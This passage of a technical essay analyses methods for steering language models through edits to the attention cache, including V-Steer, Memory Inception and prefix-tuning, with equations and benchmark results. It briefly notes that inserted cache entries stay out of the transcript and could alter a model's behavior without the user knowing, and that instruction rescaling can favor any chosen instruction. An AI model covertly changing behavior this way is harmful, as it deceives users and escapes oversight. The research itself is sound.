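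The tenfold gap between these limits may arise because steering the whole prompt distorts the cache entries that hold the user's question, while steering only the generated tokens leaves them intact. It could also arise because steering the whole prompt changes the entries for the first token, which many heads attend to regardless of the text. Gao and colleagues don't test either explanation. They chose the limits to set the range of their other experiments, so the exact numbers matter less than the gap.

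An edit to one token may have to be much stronger to have the same effect on the reply, so a higher limit doesn't make a position a better place to steer.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) points out that most steering methods either steer a single token or use the same strength at every steered token. The paper describes a written instruction as steering with a different strength at each token. Its method estimates these strengths and learns to reproduce the changes a prompt causes inside the model. On persona and instruction-following tasks, it consistently did better than steering with a constant strength and came close to or exceeded prompting. The method handles single instructions, so it would not yet replace a whole system prompt like the nurse's.

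### Steering that redirects attention

A steering vector can also spoil a reply by changing which tokens the model attends to. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied this for vectors added to queries, where the effect is easy to calculate. If $r$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ its strength, the attention score for token $j$ becomes

$$\frac{(q_i + \lambda r)\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} = \frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + \frac{\lambda\, r\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

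The ratio between the weights of two tokens $j$ and $m$ then changes by a factor of

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda\, r\cdot(k_j - k_m)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

The cached keys in that layer stay the same, but steering favors tokens whose keys point along $r$, whether or not they are relevant.

On ordinary tasks with about 250 tokens of context, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of a head's attention. Steering often moved attention from these tokens to the rest, and more so at higher strengths. On one math problem, the steered model generated a complaint that the prompt didn't give the cost of a pizza, although it did.

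Preventing all such shifts would make steering useless, because a change to a query can act only through attention. When Luo and colleagues removed the directions that account for just 20% of the variation in the keys, most of the steering effect disappeared. Instead, they find the directions in which the keys of strongly attended tokens differ most from the other keys in each head. They remove these directions from the steering vector, but only in the 20% of heads where the vector would shift the most attention. Steering can still move attention among the strongly attended tokens and among the others.

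The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Steering was meant to raise the truthfulness score, and the other two columns show whether the model can still do math (GSM8K) and answer science questions (ARC-Challenge). Those two scores are averages over steering vectors for several behaviors.

| | Truthfulness | Math | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| no steering | 46.1 | 75.2 | 66.3 |
| residual stream steering | 76.8 | 14.0 | 25.0 |
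| query steering | 66.1 | 22.5 | 34.2 |
| query steering with the remedy | 65.9 | 66.6 | 65.0 |

The remedy preserved nearly all of the steering effect and most of the model's other abilities. The model found a fact in a text of 16,000 tokens 97.8% of the time without steering, 72.6% with ordinary query steering and 88.2% with the remedy. The comparison is somewhat harsh on the other methods, though, because Luo and colleagues chose the strength that steered best and kept it for the math and science tests, where a weaker setting would have done less damage.

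Residual stream steering did even more damage, but redirected attention may not be the main reason, because steering the residual stream changes queries, keys, values and MLP outputs together. Luo and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### One vector added to every entry

When someone steers the cache itself, the simplest edit is to add the same vector everywhere. For values, this adds a constant to the head's output. If $c$ is the added vector, the new output is

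$$\sum_j a_{ij}(v_j + c) = \sum_j a_{ij}v_j + c\sum_j a_{ij} = o_i + c$$

because the attention weights sum to one. The shift doesn't depend on the query or the text. The output matrix $W_O$ then maps it to $W_O c$, so the layer adds the same extra vector to the residual stream of every later token. Someone could get exactly the same effect without touching the cache, by adding $W_O c$ to that layer's attention output at each step.

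This holds only if every value in the sum contains $c$, including the values of tokens the model has not yet written. Adding $c$ only to the system prompt's values produces a shift of $c$ times the fraction of attention that the system prompt receives. A token that gives the nurse's description a fifth of its attention gets a shift of $0.2c$, and a token that gives it almost no attention gets almost no shift.

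For keys, adding the same vector everywhere does nothing. Let $q_i$ and $k_j$ be the query and key after rotation, and add a vector $u$ to every key:

$$\frac{\exp\big((q_i\cdot k_j + q_i\cdot u)/\sqrt{d_k}\big)}{\sum_m \exp\big((q_i\cdot k_m + q_i\cdot u)/\sqrt{d_k}\big)} = \frac{\exp\big(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\big)}{\sum_m \exp\big(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k}\big)} = a_{ij}$$

The factor $\exp(q_i\cdot u/\sqrt{d_k})$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. Apart from rounding, the model would write the same text however large $u$ is.

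Adding $u$ before the rotation makes the extra score for token $j$ depend on its distance from the current token, so it no longer cancels. The edit then shifts attention toward tokens at certain distances, regardless of their content.

The cancellation also fails if the keys of later tokens are not edited. Adding $u$ only to the system prompt's keys multiplies their unnormalized attention weights by the same factor. The prompt as a whole gains or loses attention relative to the rest of the conversation, but its tokens keep the same weights relative to each other.

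### One vector added at one position

An edit to a single token's key and value behaves differently because its effect depends on the query. Suppose someone adds $u$ to the key of token $p$ alone, and let $s = q_i\cdot u/\sqrt{d_k}$. The token's attention weight changes from $a_{ip}$ to

$$a'_{ip} = \frac{a_{ip}\,e^{s}}{1 - a_{ip} + a_{ip}\,e^{s}}$$

If the token normally gets 5% of the attention, a query with $s = 2$ raises this to 28%, while a query with $s = -2$ lowers it to 0.7%. Adding $c$ to the token's value as well shifts the head's output by $0.28c$ for the first query and $0.007c$ for the second. The edit can therefore strongly affect some later tokens and barely affect others, which neither of the uniform edits can do.

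The drawback of editing a single token's value is that the edit must be large if the token receives little attention. If it receives 5% of the head's attention, the added vector must be 20 times as long to shift the output as much as adding the original vector to every value would. Such large edits are possible because they change the stored values, so the head's output is no longer limited to the convex hull of the old ones.

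### A one-time edit after prefill

*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* edits the cache at a single position to make small models reason step by step without being instructed to. The researchers built the vectors from pairs of prompts containing the same example questions. One prompt in each pair included worked solutions, usually written by GPT-4o, and the other gave only the final answers. They recorded the keys and values at the last prompt token in every layer, subtracted those of the second prompt from those of the first, and averaged the differences over all pairs to get a key vector $S^k$ and a value vector $S^v$ for each layer.

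After the model has processed a new prompt, the edit changes one token's entries in all layers:

$$k_p \leftarrow k_p + c^k S^k, \qquad v_p \leftarrow v_p + c^v S^v$$

An edit to the last prompt token's entries would come too late to affect the first word of the answer, so the researchers append a neutral token, such as a newline, and edit the entries of the token before it. The model then attends to the edited entries when it predicts the first word.

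They tested six models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the models' average accuracy when each always generated the most likely token. The written instruction was "Let's think step by step".

| Benchmark | No steering | Written instruction | Activation steering | Cache steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 59.9% | 61.1% | 60.6% | 62.6% |
| GSM8K (math) | 49.1% | 50.9% | 49.6% | 49.1% |
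| CommonsenseQA | 55.8% | 56.3% | 55.2% | 56.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 65.9% | 68.2% | 66.3% | 67.5% |

Cache steering did better than activation steering in 19 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, and better than no steering in 20. Most differences were small, and it beat the written instruction in only 13. It produced no average gain in math, where one would expect step-by-step reasoning to help most. When the models sampled their words at random, cache steering did better than no steering in only 14 of the 24 combinations.

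The edit had a much clearer effect on how the models wrote. The average answer grew from 74–160 tokens, depending on the model, to 225–329. Answers with the written instruction were only 162–211 tokens long. So the vectors produced the form of a longer argument, often without making the answer more accurate.

In a further test on a 360-million-parameter model, the researchers built a separate vector for each of five reasoning styles. The answers followed the intended style 95% of the time for numbered steps and for if-then chains, 90% for analogies, 35% for a strategy followed by its execution, and 15% for a format that labels each premise and inference. The researchers suspect that the last format was rare in the training data. The percentages are rough because each style was tested on only 20 questions, but a one-time edit evidently works best for a form that the model has already learned.

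Llama-3.1-70B benefited more than most of the small models. Cache steering raised its accuracy on a set of competition math problems from 66.2% to 73.6%, while the written instruction lowered it to 62.7%. On a set of difficult science questions, both methods raised accuracy from 40.4% to 45.0%.

Most of the effect seems to come from editing the values rather than the keys. In a test on ARC-Challenge with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, varying the key strength from 0 to 0.4 made little difference. The best strength for the values was about 6, which is large, as one would expect for an edit to a single token.

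The researchers argue that cache steering avoids the compounding that makes ordinary steering unstable, because the entries they edit don't pass through any further layers. But the effect can still accumulate within a token, because each new token attends to edited entries in every layer, and what it retrieves in one layer is part of the input to the next. The method does avoid adding the vector again at every step, which also saves time. The model needed about 10 milliseconds per token with cache steering, the same as without steering, and about 15 with activation steering.

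### Editing values alone

*Knowledge Packs* edits only the cached values, after editing keys and values together at a strength of 1 cut the share of coherent outputs to 27%. Editing only the values at the same strength kept all outputs coherent. Adding the same vector to every key would have had no effect, so the damage must come from key edits that differed between tokens, or from a mismatch between the edited keys and the keys of later tokens.

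For the value edits, the paper used 30 pairs of careful and sloppy code examples and added the difference between their cached values to a fresh cache. It then scored how many defensive programming patterns, such as error handling, the model used in 15 coding tasks.

| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| no steering | 0.60 | 1.47 |
| edited values, at the best strength | 1.93 | 2.47 |
| text in the prompt | 3.67 | 3.80 |

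The paper describes value steering as about half as strong as text in the prompt. That fairly describes the scores, but value steering's gain over no steering was only 43% of the text's gain in both models. The text appears to have been the code examples themselves, not an instruction to write careful code, so the comparison doesn't show how well a direct instruction would work.

The scores are also noisy. Qwen scored 1.93 in one experiment and 1.27 in another with the same strength and the same kind of vector. Qwen also lost coherence at a lower strength than Llama did. At a strength of 3, only 20% of Qwen's outputs were coherent, compared with all of Llama's.

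The paper also combined value steering with facts supplied through the cache. On 200 questions, steering Qwen toward a formal style made it modestly more formal and left its accuracy at about 73% up to a strength of 0.7. At 2.0, accuracy fell to 40.5%. When the facts and style guidance were both given as text, Qwen was right 77.5% of the time and more formal than with steering at 0.7. Value steering can therefore interfere with what the model retrieves from the cache, even when the text shows no visible damage.

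### Rescaling what the prompt stored

Multiplying a cached value, instead of adding a vector to it, makes a head use more or less of what is already stored for that token. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this for conflicts between a system prompt and a user. If the system prompt specifies English and the user asks for French, models are supposed to follow the system prompt, but they often don't.

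Their method, V-Steer, multiplies the values of the system instruction by a factor above 1 and those of the conflicting user instruction by a factor below 1. If $m_j$ is the factor for token $j$, the head's output becomes

$$\sum_j a_{ij}(m_j v_j) = \sum_j (a_{ij}m_j)\, v_j$$

This has the same effect as rescaling the attention weights without making them add up to one again. Suppose a head gives the system instruction 0.2 of its attention, the user's instruction 0.6 and all other tokens 0.2. Factors of 3 and 0.1 give the two instructions effective weights of 0.6 and 0.06, and the contribution of the other tokens stays the same.

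Zeng and colleagues choose which heads to edit by calculating how much each instruction contributes, through each head, to the logit of the first word of the reply. They edit only the heads in which the user's instruction contributes more. The calculation takes a single pass over the prompt, and the edit stays in the cache for the whole reply.

The table shows how often three models followed the system instruction in simple conflicts. The last column shows the results when the system prompt also said "You must always follow this constraint". That test used a slightly different prompt.

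| Model | No edit | V-Steer | Emphasis in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8% | 83.5% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1% | 74.2% | 11.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.2% | 83.2% | 31.7% |

These effects are much larger than those of the added vectors, probably because the task is easier. The prompt already states the wanted behavior clearly, so the edit only has to determine which of two instructions the model follows. Applying it also requires knowing where each instruction begins and ends. In Li's agent prompts, later tokens held the conclusion that determined the answer, so weakening the original instruction might have had little effect.

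The method works for whichever instruction researchers choose to strengthen. In another test, the user's message contained both instructions, and one came from a person with more authority, such as a CEO rather than an intern. When Zeng and colleagues strengthened the intern's instruction, Llama-3.1-8B followed the CEO's 14.9% of the time, down from 42.1%.

### Adding entries that no visible text produced

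*Memory Inception* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds new entries to the cache without changing the existing ones. The method runs a short reminder, such as a description of a personality trait, through the model and saves the keys and values of the reminder's main words. During a conversation, the model can attend to these entries in a few selected layers, although the reminder never appears in the text.

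A reminder has no natural position in the conversation, so Liu and colleagues store its keys before rotation and always place them at the same distance from the current token. The reminder therefore doesn't get further away as the conversation grows, as an instruction at the beginning would. Liu and colleagues select the layers and heads whose queries best match the reminder, which can be as few as five of the 48 layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

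The method gives the reminder entries a total weight $\pi$, which depends on how well they match the current query. The head's output is then

$$o_i^{*} = (1-\pi)\, o_i + \pi\, b_i,$$

where $b_i$ is the weighted average of the reminder's values. Unlike a constant steering vector, the reminder can have a strong effect on one token and a weak one on the next.

On personality tests, the inserted entries did better than activation steering in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They did better than a written prompt in two of four comparisons and worse in the other two. In conversations where the target style changed partway through, Qwen matched the new style better with inserted entries (a score of 0.82) than with a prompt (0.44) or activation steering (0.53). However, a second language model rated the replies produced with inserted entries lower in quality than those produced with the prompt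 (7.75 compared with 8.54). In Llama, activation steering did slightly better than the inserted entries.

Liu and colleagues also inserted advice on how to solve problems. On university physics questions, Qwen scored 76.9% with inserted advice, 75.4% with the same advice in the prompt and 73.9% with none. On a set of applied mathematics problems, it scored 63.8% with inserted advice, 67.3% with the advice in the prompt and 61.0% with none. They state in the abstract that the method outperforms prompting on both sets, but their results for the mathematics problems contradict this.

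Inserted entries use much less memory than a prompt, because the prompt's entries take up space in every layer. They also do not appear in the transcript. Liu and colleagues warn that someone could therefore use them to change a model's behavior without the user knowing.

### What a learned prefix cannot change

A developer can train the extra entries instead of computing them from text. Prefix-tuning keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a set of vectors placed before the prompt in every layer. The model computes keys and values from these vectors, and every later token can attend to them. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) proves that, in any one layer, a prefix can't change the relative amounts of attention that a token gives to the tokens after the prefix.

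The reason is again the softmax. Let $Z_P$ be the sum of the exponentiated attention scores on the prefix, and $Z_C$ the same sum for the ordinary content tokens. The prefix gets a share $\lambda_i = Z_P/(Z_P + Z_C)$ of the attention. The weight of each content token then changes from $a_{ij}$ to

$$a'_{ij} = (1 - \lambda_i)\, a_{ij}$$

If three content tokens had weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a prefix that takes half the attention reduces them to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The first still gets twice as much as the second. The head's output becomes

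$$o'_i = (1-\lambda_i)\, o_i + \lambda_i\, p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the weighted average of the prefix's values. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) describes prefix-tuning in a similar way, with $\lambda_i$ as a gate that controls how much of the prefix enters the output. If the prefix is a single token, $p_i$ is always that token's value, so the prefix pulls every output toward the same point. A longer prefix can pull different tokens toward different points, because their queries favor different parts of it.

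Petrov and colleagues conclude that a prefix can bring out and combine skills a model already has, but can't teach it a task that requires new attention patterns. Fine-tuning can teach such a task because it changes the matrices that produce queries and keys. This fits what Loos and Eberle found when they moved ordinary caches between models. Habits such as replying in German transferred easily, but most new skills didn't.

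The limit is narrower than it may sound, for several reasons:

- It concerns the ratios between content tokens, not their total share. A prefix can take nearly all of a head's attention and so hide the content almost completely.
- It applies within one layer, compared with the same layer without the prefix. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that prefixes in lower layers change the queries, keys and values of the layers above. The attention pattern there can then change in any number of ways.
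- It covers added entries, not edits to existing ones. Adding a vector to the key of one word in the nurse's description does change how much attention that word gets relative to the others.
- It assumes a given pretrained model. Petrov and colleagues also construct a transformer by hand in which one trained vector can produce any text up to a fixed length.

A real model is much less flexible than the constructed one, but a trained vector can still produce more continuations than a token can. When Petrov and colleagues prompted LLaMA-7B with each of its 32,000 tokens, it gave 24,426 different continuations. They found 46,812 different ten-token continuations by training a vector in place of the token, and their search was not exhaustive.

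*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefix-tuning changed the attention patterns of language models considerably, and that longer prefixes changed them more. This finding and the limit can both be true, because a long prefix reduces the weights of all content tokens, and prefixes in lower layers can change the ratios between those weights in higher layers. The models still performed badly with prefix-tuning, so the paper concluded that fixed attention patterns are not the main problem.

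Memory Inception's reminders have the same limit in each layer where the model can attend to them. A reminder about Priya can draw attention away from the whole description of Nurse Reyes, but in that layer it can't reduce the effect of "deadpan" on a head's output without also reducing the effect of "emergency room". V-Steer can adjust the two separately because it can rescale the values of individual words.

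### Steering a recurrent state

Mamba and RWKV are recurrent language models without an attention cache. They compress the preceding text into a fixed-size state, which they update at each token. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) adapts activation steering to these models and introduces state steering, which adds the steering vector to the compressed state instead of the residual stream.

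With a recurrent state, there is no choice of token positions to make. The edit changes the only record of the earlier text, so every later token that uses the state is exposed to it. But later tokens also overwrite the state. The update rule for the recurrent layers of Qwen3.5, the hybrid model in Loos and Eberle's experiments, shows how an edit would fade. If someone adds a matrix $E$ to the state of one layer and the text stays the same, what remains of the edit after $n$ tokens is

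$$E \prod_{t=1}^{n} \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)$$

With a decay factor $\alpha_t$ of 0.99 at every token, at most 37% of the edit would be left after 100 tokens. The parts of the edit stored under keys similar to those of the new tokens would disappear sooner. An edited entry in a transformer's cache doesn't fade in this way. Mamba and RWKV have their own update rules, so an edit would fade at a different rate in each.

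The more recent transfers of recurrent states between Qwen models, by Loos and Eberle and by Rasymas, took the new state from a model that had read the same text. But a steering vector has to work on unseen conversations. In a recurrent layer, it also can't target the system prompt alone, because the state has no separate entries for the prompt.
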